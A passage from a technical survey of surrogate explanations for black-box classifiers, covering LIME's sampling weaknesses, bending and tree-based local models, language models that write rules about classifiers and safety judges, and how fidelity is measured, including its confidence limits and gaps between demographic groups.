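A squared disagreement of 0.1094 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.33 in the probability, compared with 0.23 over the whole neighbourhood. The explainers were therefore least reliable for the instances most like the one they were meant to explain. The overall figure doesn't show this because few copies landed close by. Fitting to the network's probabilities instead of its hard labels made almost no difference. Burger's skill score, which compares the explainer with a constant guess, was also lower near the instance.

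The experiment was a hard test because every chosen point lay on the boundary. Burger also did not weight the copies by their closeness to the instance, which might have reduced the errors. But the experiment had only two features. With ten features and the same noise, only about 1.5 copies in a billion would fall within 0.3 of the instance, so almost all the evidence would come from farther away.

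Burger's second experiment tested whether the altered copies could exist. He took five numerical features from US census records: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. One generator added independent noise to each feature, and another added noise that preserved the correlations between features. The first generator broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that capital gains cannot be negative, in 72.9% of its copies, and the second did so in 73.2%.

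If a person has no capital gains or losses, adding noise makes each figure negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of copies. Preserving correlations does not prevent this, but it does reduce other unrealistic copies, such as tumours with a large radius and a small perimeter. For those two measurements, it cut the share of unusual copies from 66% to 12%. Copies drawn from the 150 most similar real census records never broke a constraint.

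LIME's own generator broke physical constraints in only 0.2% of copies, but that test used a different set of census features, which left out capital gains and losses. A separate check flagged 36% of LIME's copies as unusual, compared with 10% of real records.

The third experiment is the most troubling for anyone who reads the coefficients. Burger used LIME's fitting procedure with different sets of copies to explain a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the census data. The first set was drawn from the records of the 150 most similar real people. He made three others by shuffling the numerical features, the categorical features or all the features among those records, which changed how the features occurred together. He compared each explainer with the forest on the 50 most similar people from data he had not used for fitting.

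| Source of the copies | Mean squared disagreement | Top feature differs from first set |
|---|---|---|
| Similar real records | 0.0064 | – |
| A second draw of similar records | 0.0064 | 8.0% |
| Numerical features shuffled | 0.0064 | 16.4% |
| Categorical features shuffled | 0.0066 | 17.6% |
| All features shuffled | 0.0066 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own generator | 0.0172 | 90.0% |

Shuffling hardly changed the agreement with the forest, but it changed the most important feature for up to a fifth of the people. Chance accounts for part of this, since simply drawing the records again changed the most important feature for 8%. An analyst who compared only the disagreement figures would still have no reason to prefer one of the first five explanations to another, even when they gave an applicant different main reasons.

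LIME's own generator did clearly worse, but the test favoured the other sets because both their copies and the test cases came from similar real people. Burger points out that LIME's generator differs from those sets in several ways, including how far the copies spread, so the result does not show which difference matters. He also notes that two explainers can fit a black box equally well and still describe different aspects of it when its features interact.

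### More flexible local models

If a straight line fits badly near the instance, the analyst can fit a line that bends. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) proposes joining straight segments at points chosen by the fitting algorithm. For the loan applicant, a line with bends at 30,000 and 50,000 reproduces all five answers exactly. It rises by 0.50 per 10,000 up to the first bend, falls by 0.10 per 10,000 between the bends, and rises by 0.50 per 10,000 after the second.

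Shrestha and colleagues also changed the probing set, drawing copies directly from a ball around the instance rather than drawing them from everywhere and giving distant ones less weight. They tested the method on five datasets, three kinds of black box and six widths, using 50,000 new copies for each measurement. On average, its typical error was 64.8% lower than LIME's.

Much of that gain came from the sampling. An earlier method, LEMON, uses the same sampling with an ordinary linear model, and its error was 47% lower than LIME's. Adding the bends reduced the remaining error by 32%. For a random forest that predicted diabetes, the error at the narrowest width was 0.072 with LIME, 0.036 with LEMON and 0.009 with the bending model. But for a neural network that classified breast tumours, the bends raised the error at LIME's default width from 0.228 to 0.287.

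The bending model is also harder to read. The loan applicant now has to understand three slopes and two thresholds for income alone, and the model can include terms that combine several features. Shrestha and colleagues add up each feature's terms into a single score, which is short but no longer shows where each slope applies. They describe the model as about as interpretable as a linear one, but they did not test this with readers.

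Bouyahia and Kalogeratos propose a different solution in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (March 2026). They fit an ordinary decision tree to the altered copies and then soften its splits. An ordinary tree that splits on whether income is above 30,000 sends each applicant down one branch. The softened tree blends the two branches in proportions that change gradually around the threshold. An algorithm adjusts all the splits together to match the black box more closely.

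The measure of fidelity was R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the black box's average answer. The black box was a neural network with four hidden layers. On house prices in California, R² was 0.297 for a linear explainer, 0.890 for an ordinary tree and 0.960 for the softened tree. The softened tree was the best of the three on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, house prices in Ames, Iowa, it scored 0.713 and the linear explainer scored 0.865.

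Most of the improvement in California came from the ordinary tree, whose rules are easy to follow. Softening the questions added 0.07, but it also lets an applicant's result depend on several leaves at once. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that readers can still trace a path through the tree, though that path no longer accounts for the whole answer.

The softened tree's explanations also varied more between repeated runs. On images of handwritten digits, explanations of the same instance had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the linear explainer. A similarity of 1 means that the features have the same relative importance every time. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that the variation between runs may increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. But a bank that ran the method twice could give the same customer two different sets of reasons without knowing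 which was better.

A linear explainer with better sampling is sometimes enough. The same paper's wider comparison included GLIME, a linear variant that draws its copies closer to the instance. GLIME beat the softened tree on breast tumours (0.825 against 0.785) and on the Ames house prices (0.913 against 0.713), but did much worse on the California prices (0.465). An analyst can therefore try better sampling first, which keeps the explanation just as short, and add bends or branches only if the fit near the instance is still poor.

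## Language models that explain a classifier in words

A language model can write an explanation as a sentence instead of a tree or a weighted sum. The analyst gives it a batch of instances with the black box's answers and asks for a rule that would produce those answers, such as "The bank refuses anyone who has missed a payment." The analyst can then work out which answer the rule implies for each instance and measure fidelity by comparing these answers with the black box's, as for a tree.

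A language model can write a rule that uses ideas that are not among the features. A tree that classifies emails by their words can only test for words such as "transfer", while a written rule can mention a stranger asking for money. But language models have learned a lot about loans and emails in general, so they may write a rule that would be plausible for any bank's classifier and does not describe the one being explained.

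### MaNtLE

In *MaNtLE*, Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) trained a language model to write rules that describe a classifier. They used a program to generate about 200,000 small classification tasks, each with five features and a known rule. The names were often nonsense, as in "If twqk equal to no, then it is seldom fem". Some rules contained "and", "or" or "not", and others contained words such as "usually". They trained T5-Large, a small model by today's standards, to produce the rule from 10 to 12 labelled examples. The trained model, also called MaNtLE, can write a rule for a new classifier from ten of its predictions.

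MaNtLE's first attempt at a rule is often poor, so its best-performing version writes a candidate rule for each feature. A program then keeps the rule that matches the most classifier predictions.

Menon and colleagues compared MaNtLE with LIME and with Anchors, a later method from LIME's creators that produces short if-then rules. They used datasets on income, reoffending and travel insurance, with four kinds of classifier for each. Every method explained 100 random sets of ten instances per classifier and could make at most 15 queries per set. These are the average rates of agreement with the classifiers:

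| Method | On the ten instances explained | On new instances |
|---|---|---|
| MaNtLE, first rule written | 56% | 53% |
| MaNtLE, best of several rules | 72% | 55% |
| Anchors | 65% | 60% |
| LIME | 53% | 51% |

The paper reports that MaNtLE is 37% more faithful than LIME and 11% more faithful than Anchors. These margins are relative (72% is 37% higher than 53%) and apply only to the ten instances that MaNtLE used to write and select its rule. Anchors did better on new instances.

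Choosing the best of several rules raised agreement by 16 points on the ten examples but by only 2 points on new ones. A gap like this is expected with so few examples, because a rule can match them by chance. If five yes/no features and a black box's answers were all decided by coin tosses, there would be an 88% chance that at least one single-feature rule matched seven or more of ten answers.

The 15-query limit also put LIME at a disadvantage, because LIME could make only one altered copy of each instance instead of its usual 5,000. When Menon and colleagues gave MaNtLE 80 instances in eight batches and kept the best rule, it performed about as well as LIME did without the query limit. MaNtLE is therefore most useful when the classifier can be queried only a few times.

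MaNtLE's sentences were also easier to use in a test where 23 online workers predicted an income classifier's answers before and after reading explanations. MaNtLE's rules improved their predictions in 46% of cases and made them worse in 19%. LIME improved predictions in 15% of cases and made them worse in 38%, while Anchors improved them in 19% and made them worse in 31%, although both methods had their full number of queries in this test. Before the test, Menon and colleagues replaced words such as "seldom" with numerical confidence levels, because workers in a pilot study found the words hard to interpret.

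### Explaining language models that judge text

Many companies now use language models as judges, for example to label requests to a chatbot as harmful or harmless. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) describes how two such judges, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, make decisions. Its method uses CLoVE to explain single decisions and GloVE to combine those explanations into rules that describe the judge's overall behavior.

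In one example, someone asked how to cut the heads off some fish they were cooking, and the judge wrongly labelled the question harmful. CLoVE explains the decision in three steps:

1. A separate language model writes reasons for each possible label and shortens them to concepts. It suggests "cutting off heads" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless.
2. LIME deletes words from the question and queries the judge to find the most influential ones. "Cut off" counts towards harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" count towards harmless.
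3. A language model discards any concept that the influential words do not support.

The judge labelled the question harmful *because* of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", *despite* the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

Only LIME's queries connect the concepts to the judge's behaviour. In the first step, another model writes reasons for both labels, whatever the judge decided. The check in the third step is also loose. The words "cut off" could support "violence", "knives" or "body parts", and the check does not show which of these, if any, the judge responds to.

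GloVE groups similar concepts from many explanations, and a language model proposes several names for each group. A program called FactReasoner estimates how likely each concept is to imply each name. GloVE picks the name that the most concepts imply, merges those concepts under it, and repeats. The final rules have the form "harmful if the text contains X, despite Y".

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that finds influential words and fits a decision tree to them. The table gives the share of texts on which each explanation matched the judge.

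| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

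GloVE matched Granite Guardian's judgments 85% of the time on average, compared with 52% for GELPE. With Llama Guard as the judge, GELPE matched more often on five of the seven datasets and averaged 80%, compared with 78% for GloVE.

GELPE's wins on OpenAIMod and XSTest are misleading, because its F1 scores there were only 0.28 and 0.08, compared with 0.67 and 0.66 for GloVE. The F1 score is low when an explanation misses most of the texts in one class, so GELPE's tree probably labelled nearly everything harmless.

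Some of the highest figures are less impressive because they come from SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful requests. The rule "everything is harmful" would match a competent judge almost perfectly there. XSTest is harder because it includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, and GloVE's fidelity on it was only 74% and 60%.

Gajcin and colleagues also pasted unrelated text before and after the passages in OpenAIMod. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. The rules no longer described how the judge behaved, which an explanation should do even when the judge is wrong. Gajcin and colleagues nevertheless count the result as evidence that the rules are robust.

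In the user study, 18 employees in two groups read rules from either GloVE or GELPE and predicted the judge's labels for ten XSTest prompts. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%. This difference, about two predictions out of about 90 per group, was not statistically significant. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful, but Gajcin and colleagues conclude that participants struggled to understand the rules despite their high fidelity.

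### Taking the variables from inside the classifier

The concepts in GloVE's rules come from a different model, so the judge might not use them. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead take their variables from the classifier's own calculations. They studied small language models they had trained to classify text, for example as spam or not spam.

J-Miner translates the classifier's internal state at each position in the text into scores for the words in its vocabulary. It treats the highest-scoring words as yes/no variables. For instance, the variable "amazing" was active for a tweet that called a film "soooo bad", although the tweet does not contain the word "amazing". J-Miner keeps the variables whose activity differs most between the classifier's two answers, then fits a weighted sum or a short logical rule to those answers.

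A rule with one variable matched the classifier on 76.7% of held-out texts, averaged over six tasks. A rule with 16 variables matched it on 88.8%. For comparison, Gao and colleagues fitted a weighted sum in the same way to the presence or absence of 16 words in the text.

| Task | Most common answer every time | 16 words in the text | 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.3% |
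| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 84.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Average | 53.7% | 71.7% | 88.8% |

The rules based on internal variables also reproduced more of the classifier's mistakes. Of the 281 held-out texts that the classifier got wrong, J-Miner's rules gave the same wrong answer on 66.2%, compared with 50.9% for the rules based on words.

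The variables' names can mislead readers, because the named word appears in the text only about 10% of the times the variable activates. For one toxic comment, a rule that mentions "hate" was responding to "dark" and "shameless". Gao and colleagues tested whether such words mattered to the classifier by deleting them and querying it again. Its score moved in the direction the rule predicted 12 percentage points more often than when they deleted random words.

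An analyst who can only submit queries cannot obtain these variables. But the gap between 71.7% and 88.8% probably overstates the loss, because a query-only explainer can use broader concepts than single words, as GloVE does. Gao and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the classifier's outputs alone, and it matched the classifier on 92.8% of texts, so the text alone holds enough information to predict most of the answers. However, that network is also a black box. The main advantage of access to the internals is a short list of readable variables that the classifier has computed, although a rule that combines them may still differ from the classifier's own calculation.

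Access to a model's internals does not always help. *Pando* (2026) proves a limit on how much this access can improve predictions of the model's answers. It adds nothing if queries and a written explanation already reveal the whole decision rule. In the clinical experiments described earlier, Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra write formulas to imitate two neural networks, with and without access to their weights. The formulas' R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without.

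Query-only methods also work on classifiers that J-Miner cannot explain. J-Miner needs a copy of the model's weights, so it cannot be used on commercial models available only through an interface. It also does not work on a random forest or a points formula.

### Plausible rules from general knowledge

A language model asked to explain a bank's loan classifier could write "The bank approves people with steady incomes and clean payment records" without seeing any of the classifier's predictions. This rule may still have fairly high fidelity. Suppose the classifier predicts repayment correctly for 90% of applicants and the rule does so for 85%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15, or 78%, of applicants. A fidelity of 78% would then be no evidence that the language model had learned anything about the classifier.

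Language models tend to start with the conventional explanation. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025), a model proposed hypotheses about what determines peer reviewers' decisions, five at a time over four rounds. It began with the standards reviewers are supposed to apply, such as theoretical rigour. Later hypotheses, mostly about presentation and storytelling, explained more of the decisions.

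A better procedure is to keep showing the language model the cases its rules do not yet explain. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes a method called CLIPPER that does this. In each round, a language model sees up to 100 labelled examples, chosen mainly from those the existing rules explain badly, and writes one new rule as a short piece of code. A program then tests the rule on all the training data and rejects it if it does not help.

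With 1,200 examples, rules written this way had a 22.4% error rate on held-out data, compared with 24.8% when the same model wrote all its rules at once. Kumar and colleagues fitted the rules to true outcomes, but an analyst could fit them to a black box's predictions instead.

### Applying the rule to held-out instances

An analyst can test a written rule by applying it to instances the language model has not seen and counting how often its predictions match the black box's. This test exposes rules that fit only the examples shown, as the MaNtLE results illustrate, but not rules based on general knowledge, which will do about as well on new instances as on old ones.

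The analyst therefore needs a comparison, such as asking the same language model for a rule without showing it any of the classifier's answers, then measuring how much the answers improve the rule's fidelity. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a similar baseline for explanations of language models' behaviour, in which a model has to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. *Causality by Abstraction* (2026) has a language model write rules linking a system's inputs and outputs over time, and repeats its test with no rules and with deliberately inaccurate ones.

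The choice of held-out instances also matters. In the example of the eight loan applicants, the rule "people with steady jobs repay" describes who repays rather than what the classifier predicts, but only the two applicants the classifier got wrong show this. Including more of the classifier's mistakes makes the test more sensitive to this difference.

Who applies the rule also matters. Researchers often ask another language model to predict the classifier's answers using the explanation, because this is cheaper than recruiting people. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that these models mostly classify the text themselves and make little use of the explanation.

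The classifier had mislabeled half of the test texts, so a model that always gave the true label would match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, language models that saw only a task description and the class names matched the classifier more than 70% of the time, which means they repeated at least 40% of its mistakes without having seen any of its answers. Adding explanations brought small gains for three of the four language models tested. This is consistent with the suspicion that the models did not use the explanations, but does not prove it. Explicitly telling the models to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

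Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tested a worthless explanation that only gave the profession behind each label, such as "surgeon" for "Class 0". It scored higher than every real explanation method they tried, because the language models could again classify the texts themselves.

Both problems disappear if a program applies the rule. This is easy for CLIPPER's rules, which are already code, but not for a rule about "distressing imagery". Language models make mistakes even on simple features. In *UNMASK* (2026), Qwen3-32B agreed with a program 93.9% of the time on whether texts had properties such as a given keyword or more than two commas. An analyst who measures a rule's fidelity with such a model cannot tell whether a disagreement with the classifier comes from the rule or from the model applying it.

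If the language model proposes many rules, some will match a small held-out set by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) addresses this by proposing hypotheses from one set of responses, testing them on another, and correcting statistically for the number tested. Several rules may still pass. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, recommends keeping them all, although Li judges explanations against the data rather than against a fixed black box.

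A written explanation may also contain claims that don't affect its predictions, such as which feature mattered most, and testing on held-out instances cannot check these claims. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) audits them separately, confirming that the contributions in the text add up to the stated estimate and that the features the text cites are the influential ones.

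### Changing the names or the labels

Another way to test whether a rule comes from the classifier's answers is to make the language model's general knowledge useless or wrong. For example, the analyst can hide the names of the features and classes, so that "missed payment" becomes "feature 7". If the model then writes much worse rules, the original ones relied heavily on what the names suggested.

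When Kumar and colleagues withheld the names in eight datasets, using 250 training examples from each, the average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The names helped, but most of the information came from the examples. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) makes the same comparison and includes datasets released after the language models were trained, because a model might recognise an older dataset even without its names.

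A stricter test reverses or shuffles the labels, so that general knowledge leads to the wrong rule. If "approve" and "refuse" are swapped in the data, a rule based on the data should be reversed too. Small language models can fail at this. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave them film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped, then asked them to label new ones. Their labels followed the swapped pattern 51.6% of the time on one dataset and 52.6% on another, about the same as guessing.

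*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports a similar failure in a language model that read a neural network's weights instead of its answers. The network sorted small photographs from a well-known dataset into ten classes. After the researcher renumbered the network's outputs, the language model still described them in the dataset's usual order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all nine wrong. This was a single run, but it shows that a language model can give a memorised answer instead of analysing the weights.

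Liu and Yang's results are more encouraging. In eight of their clinical models, they reversed the effect of an established risk factor, chosen from a list that included age, unconsciousness and atrial fibrillation. An altered model might predict better outcomes for unconscious patients than for otherwise identical alert ones. GPT-6 Astra reported the reversal in 21 of 24 runs. All three misses were on the model with the weakest reversed effect.

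It also wrote a formula for each of the 32 models, and these matched the models' scores on later patients with an average R² of 0.976. General medical knowledge is unlikely to have supplied such precise numbers. The formulas matched closely but were harder to read. The typical one had 128 terms, while one that the researchers fitted themselves had 42 terms and an R² of 0.959.

GPT-6 Astra had two advantages over a language model that only reads a list of answers. It could choose its own queries and run calculations on the results, and it was told to report any effects that contradicted medical knowledge. That instruction may also have encouraged false alarms. In 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem. In 11 of those 21 runs, a program searched the model and could not find the first problem GPT-6 Astra had listed.

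## Fidelity: how agreement is measured and what the number guarantees

After fitting an explainer, an analyst usually reports a single figure, such as 95%, for how well it matches the black box. The same figure can be excellent for one classifier and worthless for another, so readers also need to know which instances the analyst tested and how well a trivial explainer would have matched the black box on those instances.

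### Agreement on labels and on scores

If both models output classes, fidelity is the share of test instances on which the explainer *c* gives the same answer as the black box *b*. With *m* test instances,

*F* = (number of instances where *c*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)) / *m*

If both output scores, analysts often average the squared differences instead:

*D* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ (*c*(*x*ᵢ) − *b*(*x*ᵢ))²

A lower *D* means closer agreement. Burger relates it to the Brier score, which compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. If borrowers repaid at exactly the rates the black box predicts, the explainer's expected Brier score would be worse than the black box's by *D*.

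Whether a given *D* is good depends on how much the black box's scores vary. A *D* of 0.01 is small if the scores are spread from 0 to 1. If they are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, it is worse than guessing 0.5 every time. R² corrects for this by dividing by the variation in the black box's scores, where *b̄* is their average:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (*c*(*x*ᵢ) − *b*(*x*ᵢ))² / Σᵢ (*b*(*x*ᵢ) − *b̄*)²

An explainer can do much better on one of the two kinds of measure than on the other. The bank in the earlier example gives four kinds of applicant repayment probabilities of 0.95, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.05. If all four are equally common, a tree that splits only on whether the applicant has a steady job assigns 0.75 to those who do and 0.25 to the rest. It matches every hard label, so its fidelity is 100%. But every score is off by 0.20, so *D* is 0.04 and R² is only 0.61.

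Papers also differ in what they call agreement with the black box. Poyiadzi and colleagues use "accuracy" and "fidelity" interchangeably, and Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) call the share of matching answers "accuracy" in *NeuroRule*. Readers therefore have to check whether a reported accuracy measures agreement with the black box or with the true outcomes.

### What fidelity implies about accuracy

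High fidelity does constrain accuracy. On the same test instances, the accuracies of the explainer (*A*_c) and the black box (*A*_b) differ by at most 1 − *F*:

1. If one model is right about an instance and the other is wrong, their answers differ, so such instances make up at most 1 − *F* of the set.
2. The two accuracies can differ only because of those instances, so |*A*_c − *A*_b| ≤ 1 − *F*.

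If the black box is 90% accurate and the explainer has 95% fidelity, the explainer's accuracy is between 85% and 95%. TREPAN's trees for heart disease were 2.7 points less accurate than the network, well within the 5.9-point gap their fidelity allowed. The explainer can also be more accurate than the black box. Kodavanti and colleagues report that their rule sets sometimes predicted true outcomes better than the neural network they imitated.

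Similar accuracy does not imply high fidelity, however, because two equally accurate models may make different mistakes.

An explainer that disagrees with the black box on only a few cases can lose all of the black box's accuracy advantage over a simple model. Suppose the black box is 93% accurate and a simple model trained on the true outcomes is 90% accurate. An explainer with 97% fidelity may be no more accurate than the simple model, and one with 95% fidelity may be less accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found this pattern in neural networks that predict numbers. Linear explainers could have a high R² against the network's predictions and still lack its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases, they predicted the true values less well than linear models trained directly on the data.

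The limit on the accuracy gap also holds only when fidelity and accuracy are measured on the same instances, and Jiménez and Pujol measured their copies on a different set for each. With a new training method, the average classification error of three kinds of neural-network copy fell by 7% to 17%, while their average disagreement with the original rose by 4% to 8%. Someone who saw only the lower error could have wrongly concluded that the copies had become more faithful.

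### Comparison with a constant answer

Suppose a black box rejects 95% of loan applicants. An explainer that always answers "reject" has 95% fidelity, although nobody can learn from it who gets a loan. A skill score takes this into account by comparing the explainer's disagreement with that of a reference:

skill = 1 − *D*(explainer) / *D*(reference)

For hard labels, *D* is the share of instances on which a model disagrees with the black box. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the explainer is no better than the reference, and a negative value means it is worse. With the black box's most common answer as the reference, three trees might score as follows:

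| Share the black box rejects | Fidelity of "always reject" | Tree's fidelity | Tree's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 97% | 1 − 0.03/0.05 = 0.40 |
| 95% | 95% | 94% | 1 − 0.06/0.05 = −0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 1 − 0.06/0.50 = 0.88 |

A fidelity of 94% is worse than a constant guess for one bank and very good for another. R² is also a skill score. It measures disagreement by squared error and uses the black box's average score as the reference. In Burger's experiment with points on a decision boundary, the average skill against a constant guess was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.26 close to the instance.

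The analyst can choose a more demanding reference. In the earlier example, a language model wrote a plausible lending rule without seeing the classifier's answers, and the rule had 78% fidelity. An explainer with 89% fidelity has a skill of 0.50 against that rule, because querying the black box halved the disagreement, from 22% to 11%. The same explainer would score higher against a weaker reference, so a skill score means little unless the analyst names the reference.

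Another solution is to measure agreement separately for each class the black box predicts. Poyiadzi and colleagues report one rate for the instances the black box labels positive and another for the rest. The average of the two rates is called balanced fidelity, and a second model that always predicts "reject" scores 50% on it.

*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) used balanced fidelity to test explanations of a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The explainer has access to the network's internal calculations and divides a photograph into regions such as windows and wheels. It awards points for each kind of region that is large enough and accepts the photograph as a school bus if the total reaches 5. One school bus earned 14 points, while an ambulance earned 2 for its wheels.

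The test photographs for the class "beagle" included 4,000 random ones and 64 that the network classified as beagles. An explainer that never classified a photograph as a beagle would have matched the network about 98% of the time. Balanced fidelity reveals this failure, but it gives the 64 photographs half the weight, so changing the explainer's answer on one of them changes the result by 0.78 percentage points.

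Easy test instances can still inflate balanced fidelity. Tredowicz and colleagues' scorecards averaged 99.0% on the three main classes, mostly because a random photograph is easy to tell apart from one of a beagle or a school bus. When the non-target photographs came from the five classes closest to the target in the network's final layer, fidelity fell to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses.

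### Sampling error

Fidelity on a test set is an estimate of fidelity on all instances of the same kind. If the analyst draws *m* instances independently, and has not used them to fit or choose the explainer, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

*F* ± 1.96 √(*F*(1 − *F*)/*m*)

If the explainer matches the black box on 920 of 1,000 held-out instances, its measured fidelity is 92%. The margin of error is 1.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 90.3% to 93.7%. Halving the margin requires four times as many instances.

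This formula fails if the two models never disagree on the test set, because it then gives a margin of zero. The analyst can instead find the highest true disagreement rate *d* that would not make this result very unlikely. The chance of seeing no disagreement in 1,000 instances is (1 − *d*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *d* is about 0.003. If the models agree on all 1,000 instances, the analyst can therefore be 95% confident that they disagree on at most about 0.3% of all instances. For a large test set of *m* instances, the limit is roughly 3/*m*.

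No sample can prove that the two models agree on every input. If both are decision trees and the analyst can read both, a program can check this quickly by looking for an input that could reach a leaf in each tree where the answers differ. But Vidal and Ferry note that the same problem is NP-hard when one of the models is an ensemble of trees.

Both confidence calculations also assume that future instances will come from the same source as the test instances. Their guarantees do not hold if the mix of applicants changes, as it did between the two probing sets, where the income tree's fidelity was 90% on one and 60% on the other.

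### Groups hidden by the average

Fidelity is an average, so it can be high even when the explainer is mostly wrong about a particular group. If fidelity is *F* and a group makes up a share *g* of the test instances, the explainer may disagree with the black box on up to (1 − *F*)/*g* of that group. With 95% fidelity and a group that makes up 10% of instances, the explainer may misdescribe up to 0.05/0.10, or half, of the black box's decisions about the group.

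If all those errors go in the same direction, the group's approval rate will be wrong by 50 percentage points. Suppose an auditor tests an explainer on 1,000 applicants, 100 of them from a minority:

| | Black box approves | Explainer approves | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 majority applicants | 720 (80%) | 720 (80%) | 900 |
| 100 minority applicants | 30 (30%) | 80 (80%) | 50 |
| All applicants | 750 | 800 | 950 (95%) |

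The black box approves the minority far less often, but the explainer predicts the same approval rate for both groups. The auditor could reach the wrong conclusion about discrimination even though the explainer has 95% fidelity.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove an exact version of this relationship. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and define the approval gap as the minority's approval rate minus the majority's. Then

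gap in explainer − gap in black box = (average of *c* − *b* in the minority) − (average of *c* − *b* in the majority)

The result follows from writing each of the explainer's answers as the black box's answer plus an error. In the table, the explainer's gap is 0 and the black box's is −50 points. The average errors are +50 points for the minority and 0 for the majority, so both sides equal 50. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so if the explainer had wrongly approved 25 minority applicants and wrongly refused another 25, its approval gap would be correct, but it would still misdescribe half of the decisions about minority applicants.

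Balagopalan and colleagues measured how often such differences occur in practice. They explained neural networks and logistic regressions (weighted sums converted to probabilities) trained on four datasets. This table shows how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the overall average, in percentage points, when the black box was a neural network:

| Prediction | Groups compared | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
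|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Large gaps were therefore uncommon, but an analyst could not have ruled them out from overall fidelity, which was above 85% for every LIME explainer. The largest gap is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over five repetitions. When the black box was a logistic regression, no gap exceeded 3.7 points, perhaps because simple explainers can imitate a simple model well for everyone.

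The fidelity gap between groups also depends on the measure. For a decision tree that explained a logistic regression's predictions of death in intensive care, fidelity differed between men and women by 1.2 points when measured as the share of matching labels and by 8.1 points when measured by AUROC. AUROC measures how well the tree ranks the patients the regression predicts will die above the others. The regression predicted death for few patients, so errors about them hardly affected the share of matching labels.

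It is hard to predict which group's explanations will have the lowest fidelity. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes research on healthcare predictions in which LIME and another method had lower fidelity for minority patients. The researchers attributed this to those patients' underrepresentation in the training data. But Balagopalan and colleagues found that the smallest group did not always have the lowest fidelity. Balancing the groups in the explainer's training data did not reliably narrow the fidelity gap, and in one case substantially widened it.

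Making the black box itself fairer worked better. After Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the bar exam network to reduce differences between racial groups, the average gap in the tree's fidelity between groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. When they pushed the retraining further, the network predicted a pass for over 99% of students, so an explainer that always predicts "pass" would match it almost perfectly for most groups.

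Because State and colleagues measure fidelity leaf by leaf, a rejected applicant can see how reliable the tree is for the rule that applied to them. But some leaves receive few test instances. If a leaf receives 20 and matches the black box on all of them, its true disagreement rate could still be as high as 14%.

### Fidelity and size

An analyst can usually raise fidelity by making the explainer larger. For the eight loan applicants, though, a tree with one question matched the black box no better than a tree with none, so there is no reason to choose it. The trees with zero and two questions form a Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another.

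Kodavanti and colleagues search for the whole frontier. Their program starts with many sets of rules, then repeatedly combines and alters them, favouring sets that no other set beats on both fidelity and the total number of conditions. An analyst can then compare the results and decide whether another five conditions are worth an extra point of fidelity. With a single penalty for size, as in the earlier formula, the analyst has to decide this before seeing the options.

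Making the second model larger often improves fidelity by less and less. In the J-Miner rules for text classifiers, the first variable halved the disagreement with the classifier, compared with always giving the most common answer. The next 15 variables together removed about another quarter of the original disagreement.

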